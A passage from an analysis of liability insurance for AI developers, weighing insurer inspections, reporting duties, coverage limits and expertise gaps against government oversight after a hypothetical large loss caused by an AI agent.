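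An insurer's inspections share some weaknesses with an official's, since the developer could hide the log from its insurer too. Insurers can usually refuse to pay a customer that lied to them, which would discourage lying but leave the victims without compensation. The law could make the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer, as many countries do with compulsory car insurance.

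The insurer also has no reason of its own to tell anyone else what it finds. Warning the public about the office agent could lead to claims against its own customer. Critics of this approach cite insurers that encouraged policyholders to hide information. A duty to report serious test failures to the authority would fix this, but it might make developers less open with the insurer.

Two billion dollars is only 1% of the $200 billion disaster, but according to the paper, exposure beyond a certain size of loss would probably not lead to much more safety work. That seems plausible for a weakness like the agent's, because the same fix prevents both small and large attacks. Cover limited to catastrophes would do nothing for the million users who lost $30 each.

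Insurers may also be unable to judge the risk, since most of the experts work for developers. The paper argues that a government agency would have the same problem, and that insurers can demand specific precautions even when they can't calculate an exact price. In the nuclear industry, insurers' engineers work alongside the government's resident inspectors, whose legal powers don't depend on an insurance contract.
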